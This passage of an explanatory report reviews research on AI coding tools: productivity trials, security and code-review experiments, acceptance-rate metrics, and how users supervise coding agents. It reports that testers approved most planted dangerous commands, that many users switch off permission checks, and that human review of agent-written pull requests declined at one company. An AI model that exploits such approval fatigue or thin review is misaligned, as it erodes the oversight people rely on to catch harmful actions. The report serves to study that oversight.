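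The gain was modest in absolute terms. Microsoft's developers each completed an average of 0.86 pull requests a week before the experiment, so a 27% increase is about one extra per month. The average is low partly because many developers completed none in a typical week.

### Why the results differ

The trials differ in almost everything that could affect the outcome.

| Trial | Work | Tools | Measure | Result with AI |
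|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | A new toy program | Copilot, 2022 | Time until the tests passed | 56% less time |
| Paradis and colleagues | A set task in unfamiliar code | Google's internal tools, 2024 | Time spent on the task | 21% less time |
| Cui and colleagues | Ordinary work at three companies | Copilot, 2022–2023 | Pull requests per week | 26% more |
| Becker and colleagues | Chosen tasks in familiar projects | Mostly Cursor with Claude, early 2025 | Author's time, including changes after review | 19% more time |

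Better tools can't explain the pattern, because the slowdown came with the newest models in the table. Newer tools may even give developers somewhat more to check. Copilot in 2022 was an autocomplete tool, while METR's participants used Cursor's agent on 55% of the tasks where AI was allowed and may have had larger changes to check. None of these trials varied the size of the output, so this is a guess.

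Familiarity explains more, because an AI tool can save a freelancer who has never written a web server the time needed to look up how one works, while a maintainer with five years on a project already knows where her change belongs. Small exercises also resemble a model's training data more closely than an old project with its own rules does. But Cui and colleagues found gains among developers doing their ordinary jobs, many of them presumably in code they knew, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation.

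Peng and colleagues timed developers only until their code passed the tests, which leaves out the work of making code fit to merge. METR's trial included the time developers spent on that work and on reviewers' requests.

The weekly count of pull requests could rise even if each task took longer. Developers might spend more hours coding because it has become less tiring, or choose smaller tasks. Cui and colleagues argue that company conventions keep the size of pull requests fairly stable. That is plausible for autocomplete in 2022, but an agent that can produce a whole pull request may disrupt those conventions.

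Measurements vary across the wider research. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 indicators of productivity and related outcomes in studies of AI coding assistants, while a single study typically used five. They conclude that the assistants can help but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for all settings. Before applying one of these percentages to itself, a team should check whether its developers know the code and whether the trial measured time until the change was ready to merge.

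### METR's second trial

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools. METR (2026) reported in February data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. The newcomers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones. METR again assigned each task at random but paid $50 an hour instead of $150.

The ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, these estimates correspond to 82 and 96 minutes. The earlier figure of 119 minutes covers all 16 original developers, not only the ten who returned, so the change from 119 to 82 is not a clean before-and-after comparison.

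METR considers the new figures unreliable because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Of those who joined, between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI. One developer said he held back tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20 hours.

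Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand, and AI cuts eight of them to 95 minutes and the other two to 20. Across all ten, AI saves 20% of her time. If she keeps the two tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, METR measures a saving of only 5%, even though the remaining tasks are still assigned fairly at random.

This argument assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI would speed up. In the first trial, they expected AI to save them time, but on average it slowed them down. They were still right about which tasks suited AI better than others, which is enough to produce the bias, so METR has good reason to think that its estimates understate the speedup.

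It is harder to tell which way other problems skew the results. Some developers said the quality of their finished work depended on whether they could use AI. Some left tasks undone when METR forbade AI, and one did none of those tasks. People who worked on something else while an agent ran also had trouble reporting their time. If an agent runs for 40 minutes while its user answers email and fixes another bug, it isn't clear how many of those minutes to count toward the task.

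METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase. It also bases this view on conversations with participants, though the first trial gave reason to doubt developers' own accounts. METR is therefore cautious about the very large speedups some participants reported.

Because developers' reluctance to work without AI will probably grow as tools improve, METR began changing its methods in February 2026. It is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that people follow the rules. It could also set the tasks itself, which would prevent developers from holding any back but lose the realism of the first trial. Another option is to assign each developer to work either always or never with AI. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks,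 but those who dislike working without AI might not sign up, and METR would need more participants to detect the same effect. METR's *February 2026 progress report* also mentions automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

A later estimate from METR's website is far higher but doesn't come from a trial. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Using standard economic models, he calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of the company's researchers. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. The calculation assumes that a line of code in 2026 is as good and as concise as one written before 2025, so the estimate would be too high if contributors now merge longer code or check it less closely.

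### The time that reviewers and maintainers spend

All four trials focus on the person who writes the code. If an author saves 20 minutes and her colleague needs 25 more to review the change, the team loses time, but the trials that timed individual tasks would record a gain. An author who reads her AI tool's code less carefully can also look faster because someone else finds the mistakes. METR's measure captures part of this extra work because it includes the time authors spend on changes after review, but METR didn't time the reviewers. Authors spent 15 minutes on these changes with AI and 9 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

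Reviewers in METR's trial may also have had more code to read, and the developer's time doesn't include that work. Developers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast task time with AI, though this difference wasn't statistically significant either. In the trials by Peng et al. and Paradis et al., the task didn't include code review by colleagues.

In Cui and colleagues' review data from Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about six percentage points from an average of 60%. The researchers reasonably take this as a positive sign of quality, but reviewers with more pull requests to handle might also approve them more readily. The number of comments per pull request would help separate these explanations, since hurried reviewers would probably write fewer. The estimated change in comments is a 23% increase, but it is so uncertain that a fall of about 30% also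 fits the data.

At Accenture, developers with Copilot ran 92% more builds, which turn source code into a working program, and the success rate of those builds fell by 17%. The lower success rate could mean extra work for developers. They may have accepted suggestions first and then run a build to check whether the code worked. Cui and colleagues saw no such fall at Microsoft.

The trials also provide little evidence about problems that take time to appear, because none of them followed the code to see how often it failed or how hard it was to change a year later. METR reasoned that merged code in its trial rarely contained mistakes because the projects had strict reviewers, but it didn't track defects after the merge. Developers' experience with the tools may also matter over longer periods. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows the same developers for 28 months, while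 METR's participants completed most of their tasks within about two months. Testing maintainability requires a separate experiment in which one developer writes the code with or without AI and another later changes it. *Echoes of AI* presents the first such trial to focus on how maintainable AI-assisted code is.

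## Experiments on how well people check AI-written code

To measure how well developers checked the code, and not just how long they took, researchers need to know what is wrong with it. They usually plant the faults themselves or set tasks with well-known pitfalls.

Suppose a reviewer approves an AI-written refund function that lets a customer cancel the same order twice. She may have trusted the tool too much, been too tired to read closely, or not known enough about refunds to recognise the fault. The remedy depends on the cause. A warning might correct misplaced trust and a lighter workload might prevent fatigue, but neither would help if she didn't know enough about refunds.

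### Security mistakes with an early assistant

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people short programming tasks with security pitfalls. Two-thirds were undergraduates and 15% were professionals. The researchers randomly assigned 33 participants to use an assistant based on Codex, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, while the other 14 worked without one. Everyone could search the web. The researchers then judged how secure each answer was.

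| Task | Secure answers with AI | Secure answers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a message | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message digitally | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in the language C | 21% | 14% |

Each person in the smaller group accounts for seven percentage points, so these figures are rough. Across all five tasks, after adjustment for security training, student status and experience, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.056). The paper is also inconsistent on the database task. In the AI group, 36% of participants left their code open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form. The figure for the other group is 7% in the text but 21% in the table, and the difference between the groups is significant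 only with the lower figure.

On every task, people with the assistant were on average more confident that their answers were secure. Among those whose encryption code was insecure, the average confidence rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it. One participant received code for signing messages, fixed a missing import and wrote tests to check that it gave correct results. The code passed and the participant submitted it, but it wasn't secure.

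Participants who gave insecure answers also trusted the assistant more than those who gave secure ones. Trust may have stopped them from looking for problems, but people who know little about security also have less reason to doubt the assistant's output. In the combined analysis, never having taken a security class was associated with about as large a drop in security as having the assistant. On the encryption task, participants without security experience copied 22% of the assistant's outputs, while those with experience copied 9%. The message-signing task showed no such gap. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of misplaced trust from that of lack of knowledge.

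Other experiments have had mixed results. Perry and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that was inconclusive, but it used a weaker model and only tasks in C. *Echoes of AI* reports that code written with Copilot had fewer bugs in the ANZ Bank trial, but the exercises weren't about security. The 2022 percentages are a poor guide to what professionals produce with current agents.

### Starting from an automated review

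By 2024, some open-source projects were also using AI tools to review code. A reviewer who reads the tool's comments first might find more faults, or might stop looking in places the tool hadn't flagged. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* with 29 developers, who had an average of 11 years' programming experience. All but one were working professionals.

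The researchers planted 48 issues, ranging from misleading documentation to logic errors, in small Java and Python programs. They analysed 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. In the first, reviewers had no existing review to work from. In the second, they started with a review by ChatGPT, using GPT-4. In the third, they started with a review that covered every planted issue, which the researchers had written but told participants was the work of an AI tool.

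| | No starting review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes spent, average | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence out of 5, average | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average, and the reviewers' final reviews covered a median of 50%. That figure would have been about 71% if reviewers had found half of the issues ChatGPT missed. They may have found fewer because those issues were harder to find, but their comments also clustered around the lines ChatGPT had mentioned, which suggests anchoring, a tendency to stay close to a starting point.

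Reviewers who started from ChatGPT's comments reported more issues in total, but the additional issues were mostly minor, and these reviewers did not find more of the serious ones. Two outside developers rated the planted issues as more serious on average than the others ChatGPT had raised. One issue ChatGPT missed was that a program meant to convert numbers to base 16 used base 8.

The reviewers didn't save time either. The longer averages in the table could be due to chance, but even reviewers with a complete review had to read each comment and check it against the code. Confidence hardly changed, unlike in Perry's experiment, so it is less likely that reviewers stopped early because the tool had made them overconfident. They may have used up their effort on the comments they were given.

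The experiment had only 24 reviews per condition, so its estimates are imprecise. The estimated effect of ChatGPT's review on the odds of finding a planted issue was almost exactly zero, but the margin of error runs from about half the odds to about double. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) describes starting from an AI review as counterproductive, which is too strong. Reviewers did about as well on the planted issues with an AI review as without one, but they saved no time.

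Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers read the code before seeing the automated comments, though they didn't test this order. They also describe an earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues, in which existing comments on a change helped reviewers find certain kinds of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked. A newer tool would probably catch more than 42% of the planted issues, but a reviewer who only checks its comments would still miss whatever the tool missed.

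### What an AI label changes

Tufano's experiment used programs that were not AI-written, so it couldn't show whether people read AI code differently. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested the effect of believing that code came from an AI tool. They showed participants human-written Python code from before October 2021, with some sections labelled as the work of a fictional tool, CodeForgeAI. Other participants saw the same sections without the label, so differences in the code couldn't affect the comparison.

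The participants were 32 practitioners from 20 organisations, with an average of seven years' experience. Each reviewed four files of about 77 lines while a device tracked their eyes. They looked at labelled code for longer, especially where the code was complex. On one 25-line section, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%.

The label didn't change how far reviewers' eyes jumped between points. Short jumps usually mean line-by-line reading and long ones mean skimming, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time without being more thorough. But a reviewer who reads the same lines twice makes jumps of the same length and may still notice more. The researchers planted faults in the files without scoring whether anyone found them, so the experiment can't show whether the extra time helped. It does count against the idea that professionals relax as soon as they see an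 AI label.

Trust may affect what reviewers look for more than how long they look. In interviews, participants who trusted AI more tended to expect untidy code and check its style, while those who trusted it less checked its logic. A reviewer who expects only untidiness could miss a wrong calculation. These are self-reports, and the eye-tracking data showed no consistent difference between participants who said they had changed their criteria and those who said they hadn't.

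The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used the prompt. Some compared the code with it to see whether the tool had done what the developer asked. The prompt gives reviewers some information about the purpose of a change, which Microsoft's reviewers had trouble finding out.

Khojah and colleagues left out tests so that participants would concentrate on reading. They cite a 2020 experiment by Bertram and colleagues in which reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when the change was labeled as machine-written. Shifting attention to the tests is risky with coding agents, because they often write the tests too.

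### Learning a library with AI help

Developers can recognise misuse of a library only if they have learned how it works. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less when an AI tool helps them. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Most had at least seven years' experience. All participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and a random half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

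Anthropic, where Tamkin works and whose fellowship programme supported Shen, reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The paper gives a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was statistically significant (*p* = 0.01). The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill most relevant to checking code, though Shen and Tamkin had not planned that comparison. They suggest that people learned by fixing their own mistakes. Participants without AI ran into a median of three errors, compared with one for those with AI.

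How people used the assistant may also matter. Four participants who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, and two who generated code and then asked questions about it averaged 86%. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or capable ones may have scored well anyway. Groups of two and four are also too small to base advice on.

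Shen and Tamkin's experiment measured how much participants learned about something new, not whether they lost existing skills. Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, and nobody asked them to review code. But unlike Perry and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin tested what people knew after working with or without AI, so their result is better evidence that AI use can itself leave people with less of the knowledge they need for checking code. A developer who delegates all her work on a new library may later have to review an agent's changes to it.

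### Why fatigue is still an open question

Many reviewers say the volume of AI-written code wears them out, but none of these experiments compared a light workload with a heavy one. Perry's participants worked on tasks in random order for up to two hours, and the researchers saw no sign that tiredness affected the answers. Khojah's participants reviewed four short files, and the order did not clearly affect how long they looked at the code. These results provide little evidence about developers who review many pull requests in a day.

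The best hint comes from an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues on ordinary code, which Tufano and colleagues summarise. Its 106 participants were more likely to find a bug if the file containing it came first in the review. They may have become tired, run short of time or assumed that the most important file came first. Whatever the reason, the result is a concern when agents' pull requests change dozens of files.

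A better test would give reviewers the same faulty code early and late in a long session. Adding Khojah's labels would show whether trust makes the problem worse, and comparing reviewers who know the subject with those who don't would show how much that knowledge reduces it. The researchers would have to score the faults reviewers found, as Tufano's study did, rather than only track where they looked.

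### Code that another developer has to change

Some faults do no harm until somebody has to change the code. *Echoes of AI* tested for this harm in a two-phase trial with 151 participants, 95% of them professionals. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. In the second, 75 other developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

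The second group took about as long whether or not the original developer had used AI, and the quality of their finished code didn't differ significantly. The researchers measured quality with CodeHealth, a score that falls when code has features such as deep nesting. The lead researcher works for CodeScene, the company that makes CodeHealth.

The trial could have detected a large penalty but would probably have missed a small one. The researchers wanted 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation and a 17% chance of detecting one of a fifth. Timing was also imprecise, because nearly half of all participants took breaks and many of the times are participants' own later estimates.

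In the first phase, developers used AI or not according to their habits and preferences, so the two groups differed in other ways. The AI users included more Java beginners, which should have made their code harder to extend, if anything. The researchers adjusted for this in part of their analysis. They passed on only solutions that had met the acceptance tests, so the trial provides no evidence about plainly broken AI-written code.

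The trial ran in late 2024 and early 2025, mostly before coding agents, and each solution went through only one later change. In both groups, a stranger took over the code, so the trial couldn't measure what a team loses when a developer stays on the project but never understood the code she submitted.

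## Acceptance rate as a measure of AI coding tools

Experiments are slow and expensive, but an AI coding tool can record what its users do with every suggestion. Companies often summarise these records as the acceptance rate, the number of suggestions accepted divided by the number shown.

### What the tools record

*Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2022 version of Copilot, which displayed a suggestion in grey when the developer paused. She accepted it with a keystroke, usually Tab. If she pressed Escape or typed something different, the tool logged a rejection, even if she hadn't read the suggestion. Google excludes some of these cases by counting a suggestion only if it stays visible for about three-quarters of a second. Acceptance rates from two companies therefore aren't directly comparable.

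Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, also tracked what happened after developers accepted a suggestion. These are averages for 2,047 Copilot users over four weeks:

| Event | Average per developer |
|---|---|
| Copilot could have made a suggestion | 13,085 |
| Copilot showed one | 1,872 |
| The developer accepted it | 504 |
| It was unchanged after 30 seconds | 329 |
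| It was unchanged after ten minutes | 241 |
| It was mostly unchanged after ten minutes | 382 |

The acceptance rate was 27%. Developers changed or deleted about a third of the accepted suggestions within 30 seconds and just over half within ten minutes, though many of these edits were small.

The acceptance rate also differs from the share of code written by AI, which is the number of accepted characters divided by all the characters a developer adds. Suppose two tools each show 1,000 suggestions of 50 characters, and developers accept 300 from each. Both tools have an acceptance rate of 30% and contribute 15,000 characters. If the developers using each tool type another 15,000 characters themselves, AI has written half the code in both cases. But if 90% of the first tool's characters and only 30% of the second's remain after ten minutes, that is 13,500 characters from the first and 4,500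 from the second.

### Why vendors adopted it

Companies sell these tools as a way to raise productivity, which they can't measure directly. They can test how well a model fills in a hidden piece of code, but a long piece has many acceptable answers. Tools can also do worse with real users, and Ziegler and colleagues cite a Microsoft tool whose top five suggestions included the right answer 90% of the time in such tests but 70% in use. For these reasons, researchers had already begun to count how often people accepted suggestions.

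Ziegler and colleagues, who all worked at GitHub, studied which usage records best matched developers' own sense of their productivity. They emailed a survey to 17,420 users of Copilot's free preview and matched 2,047 replies to usage data. The survey asked users how much they agreed with 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", and the researchers averaged the answers into one score.

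Acceptance rate had the highest correlation with that score, at 0.24. Accepted characters per hour had a correlation of 0.16. The share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after ten minutes had no correlation with the score. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a developer can benefit from a suggestion she then rewrites, because it gives her a template.

A correlation of 0.24 means acceptance rate accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the scores. The correlation was also only slightly higher than the 0.23 for the share of shown suggestions that developers accepted and left mostly unchanged for 30 seconds.

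The result is not evidence that the accepted code was correct, because the researchers didn't check it. A developer who likes the tool may accept more suggestions and also feel more productive, whether or not the code works. People can be wrong about how secure their code is, as Perry's experiment found, or about how fast they are working, as METR's first trial found. Ziegler and colleagues imagine a faulty Tab key that accepts 80% of suggestions by accident, which would raise the acceptance rate without helping anyone.

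GitHub (2024) nevertheless advised customers who trained their own version of Copilot to track acceptance rates to see how much it was improving.

### Accepting first and checking later

Mozannar and colleagues asked 21 programmers to spend up to 20 minutes on a coding task with Copilot. Each participant then watched a recording of the session and labelled every segment with one of 12 activities, such as writing new code or checking a suggestion. Checking suggestions took the most time, an average of 22.4% of the session, compared with 14% for writing new code. Participants accepted 34% of suggestions overall, but individual rates ranged from 14% to 61%.

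Participants sometimes accepted a suggestion without fully checking it, intending to check it afterwards. Some wanted to see the code in the editor's normal colours, which are easier to read than grey. Others were receiving a function one line at a time and couldn't judge the first line until they had seen the rest. Participants later edited 53% of the suggestions they accepted this way, compared with 18% of those they had checked first.

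Participants checked 53% of these suggestions immediately after accepting them. They may have checked some of the others later and never checked the rest. The log records an acceptance in every case, whether or not the developer reviewed the code. A low acceptance rate isn't a sign of careful review either. While writing new code, participants accepted only 7% of the suggestions that appeared, and they often typed past the rest without stopping to assess them.

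The exact percentages may not apply to regular users, because 11 of the 21 participants had never used Copilot and all worked on set exercises. But the habit makes sense for any tool that shows code in small pieces.

Mozannar and colleagues recommend measuring how many accepted suggestions survive for a set period, such as ten minutes. GitHub has since moved in this direction. In *The road to better completions*, it reports a 20% increase in characters that users accepted and kept, and a 12% higher acceptance rate. Survival is a better measure than acceptance of how much code a tool contributes, but it also counts code that nobody reads.

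### Google's figures

*AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) reports that Google's engineers accepted 37% of code completions. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) gives 45% for March 2025. It also reports a 68% acceptance rate for Transform Code, a feature that makes small edits from an engineer's description. Engineers are more likely to accept an edit they have just asked for than a completion that appears while they are typing, so the higher rate doesn't mean that Transform Code writes better code.

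Google's figures for the share of code written by AI depend heavily on whether it counts pasted text. Excluding pasted text, AI's share of characters rose from 50% in 2024 to 70.6% in 2025. The 2025 share was only 28.7% with most pasted text included, so comparing that figure with the 2024 one would wrongly suggest a decline. The two 2025 percentages imply that for every 100 characters engineers accepted from the tool, they typed about 42 and pasted about 207.

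### A useful signal for product teams

Acceptance rate is most useful when a company randomly assigns similar users to two versions of the same tool. Google did this for two weeks with more than 2,500 engineers in each group. Giving the model more relevant code to work from raised the acceptance rate by 5% and the share of code written by AI by 11%. This is good evidence that engineers found the new suggestions worth keeping more often.

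Rejected suggestions also take up developers' time and attention. Chandra and Tabachnyk write that the author of the code increasingly becomes a reviewer, and that Google usually sets targets for acceptance to balance the effort of reviewing suggestions against their value. A team could increase the amount of AI-written code just by showing more suggestions, even if this annoyed users, but a falling acceptance rate would reveal the problem.

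Problems begin when a company treats the acceptance rate as a goal in itself. Ziegler and colleagues point out that a tool could cut each suggestion in half and show the halves one after the other. A developer who wanted the code would then accept twice, which would raise the rate without giving her anything more.

A tool can also raise its acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) draws on 66,329 records of developers using an AI tool, with the aim of hiding suggestions they would probably reject. Suppose developers accept 30 of 100 suggestions, and the tool then hides 40, including four they would have accepted. The rate rises from 30% to 43% (26 of 60), although developers accept four fewer suggestions. They may still prefer the tool that shows them fewer.

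Acceptance rate also depends on how quickly suggestions appear and how they are presented. Google raised its tool's acceptance rate by 17% by reusing recent suggestions, which made them appear sooner and change less as the engineer typed. This made the tool more pleasant to use, but the higher rate is not evidence that the code had fewer bugs.

Devin's *The Golden Metrics* argues that vendors can game acceptance rates too easily and proposes counting characters per opportunity, so that a tool scores nothing when it makes no suggestion. Devin sells a competing product, and its measure has the opposite bias, towards long code.

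Tabachnyk and colleagues describe acceptance rate and the share of code written by AI as proxies, and they measured productivity separately using difference-in-differences. This method compares the change in a group that adopted a tool with the change over the same period in a group that did not. Engineers who adopted Transform Code completed 17.5% more reviewed changes a month than expected from this comparison. Because engineers chose when to start using it, some may have adopted it just as they entered a busy period of coding. In METR's first trial, developers accepted just under 44% of Cursor's suggestions, close to Google's 45% for completions, but took longer with AI than without it.

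### When an agent asks for permission

With a coding agent, there may be no single suggestion to accept, so the nearest equivalent is a request for permission. Claude Code long asked by default before it changed a file or ran a command, and Anthropic could count how often users agreed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts the rate at 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97%. Neither post explains how the company counted, so the difference may not be a real increase.

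Users might approve almost everything because almost every request is harmless, or because they have stopped reading. Anthropic calls the second possibility approval fatigue. The approval rate can't separate the two, as a simple formula shows:

*a* = (1 − *b*)*g* + *bm*

Here *a* is the approval rate, *b* is the share of requests that are harmful, *g* is the share of harmless requests the user approves, and *m* is the share of harmful ones she approves. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful and she approves 98% of the harmless ones. If she catches every harmful request, her approval rate is 97%. If she catches none, it is 98%.

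Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know what the study was measuring. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. An automatic check developed by Anthropic blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is some of the most direct evidence that repeated approval makes people less careful, which the experiments on code review didn't settle. But Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the timing of the dangerous commands at random, and testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked through fastest. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, so developers at work may be more careful. Anthropic published the results to justify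 making the automatic check the default.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's individual actions but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. They may read plans more closely, or they may have preferences about an approach that they don't have about a routine command.

### Switching on automatic approval

The 97% approval rate covers only the actions that users were asked to approve. According to Anthropic's August post, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

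Experienced users give Claude more freedom. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

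Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but users who no longer receive approval requests have to interrupt to stop an action they could previously have refused. Users also interrupt for other reasons. Of the interruptions Anthropic analysed, 32% supplied missing technical information or corrections, and 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the tool more from the start than those who gave up early.

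Data from companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models suggests that people supervise agents less on harder tasks. Humans appeared to be involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't see whether someone reviewed the result later.

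On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making the automatic check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Users in this mode see far fewer approval requests, so an approval rate covers even less of what the agent does. They can still judge the finished change. When an agent submits that change as a pull request, the merge rate measures how often people accept it as a whole.

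## Review at one company that doubled its output

A steady merge rate doesn't show how much attention reviewers gave each pull request. If a team opens twice as many pull requests and still merges four out of five, its reviewers have to make twice as many decisions, even if they have no more time to make them.

### What happens when reviewers get busier

The load per reviewer is the number of pull requests divided by the number of reviewers. How much a heavier load matters depends on how busy the reviewers already were. In the simplest model of a queue, pull requests arrive at random, their reviews vary randomly in length, and one reviewer takes them in order. The average wait before she starts on a pull request is

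*W* = *u* / (1 − *u*)

where *u* is the share of her review time in use and *W* is measured in average reviews. At *u* = 0.45, the wait is about 0.8 of a review. If her load doubles, *u* rises to 0.90 and the wait to 9 reviews. With half-hour reviews, that is an increase from about 25 minutes to four and a half hours. A busy reviewer has little slack in which to clear a backlog, so the wait grows without limit as *u* approaches 1.

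Sharing the work shortens the wait. With two reviewers and one queue, the same increase in *u* raises the wait from about a quarter of a review to 4.3 reviews. Waits are longer when work arrives irregularly, for instance when a developer runs six agents and submits all their work at once. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) compares a simulated team of two reviewers with a standard queueing formula, and the wait rises steeply in both as the reviewers get busier. This confirms that the simulation follows the theory, but it doesn't show that real teams behave the same way.

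*Queue & AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that AI can lengthen a queue even while reducing the average human time per task. This can happen when some tasks take much longer than others. Suppose tasks reach one person at random, one every 75 minutes on average, and each takes her exactly an hour. With AI, nine in ten take her half an hour to check, but one in ten takes four hours because she has to redo a bad draft. The average time per task falls from 60 to 51 minutes, but the average wait rises from 120 to 137 minutes because other tasks are held up behind the long ones.

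A team with too much to review can let pull requests wait, find more reviewers, examine each change less closely, or automate some of the checking. *Queue & AI* also points out that careful reading causes more total delay when the queue is long, because every task behind the current one has to wait. Reviewers therefore face more pressure to skim as the queue grows.

### A company with a public target

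*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by Hao He and colleagues, examines a company that used all four options. The unnamed, mid-sized company has several hundred engineers and sells customer support software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineering productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month.

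The company put no limit on its developers' use of commercial AI coding tools. Developers used Cursor at first and then mostly Claude Code. Average monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The company gave the researchers its data but took no part in the analysis or writing.

The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers used difference-in-differences, as Google did for Transform Code, because early adopters already opened far more pull requests than their colleagues before they had the tools, so simply comparing AI users with non-users would have been misleading. If a developer went from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after she started using AI, while colleagues whose AI use stayed the same went from 20 to 22, the estimated effect is four pull requests a month. The design is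 called "staggered" because developers started in different months.

The basic equation is

log *y*ᵢₜ = *α*ᵢ + *β*·*Adopted*ᵢₜ + *γ*·*Post*ₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

Here *y*ᵢₜ is the number of pull requests developer *i* opened in month *t*, and *α*ᵢ is her usual level of output. *Adopted* is 1 in months when she used AI, *Post* is 1 after the June announcement, and *ε* is the remaining variation. A coefficient of *β* log points means output was multiplied by e^*β*.

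### How output doubled

In early 2025, active developers opened an average of 21 pull requests a month. In April 2026, the tenth month after the announcement, they opened 43. On the company's own measure, which counts merged pull requests and includes months when an engineer opened none, output rose 2.31 times.

Output barely changed at the announcement. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing as she used it more, doubling after about nine months. The researchers couldn't separate the effect of practice from that of better models, because spending on the tools was rising steeply while new models came out. A made-up release date they tested, in August 2025, appeared to have as large an effect as some of the real ones.

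The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%, even though a target based on the number of pull requests gives developers a reason to make them smaller. But the number of files per pull request didn't rise, so some of the extra lines may be wordier code. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in output.

### Who reviewed the extra pull requests

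By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests had the company's label for AI-written work. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times since early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer had doubled. Output per developer had also doubled, which implies that the number of active authors grew by about half, keeping pace with the number of reviewers, and that the load on reviewers rose because each author produced more.

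The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a substantive review, meaning one with a written comment, fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84% of pull requests. A typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but her approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

These percentages understate the increase in code that people left unreviewed, because the total also grew. The table scales the figures to a starting total of 100 pull requests. Its numbers are calculated from the published percentages and the 3.1-fold growth, and are not counts reported by the researchers.

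| | Start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person, with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by a person, approval only | 50 | 146 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |
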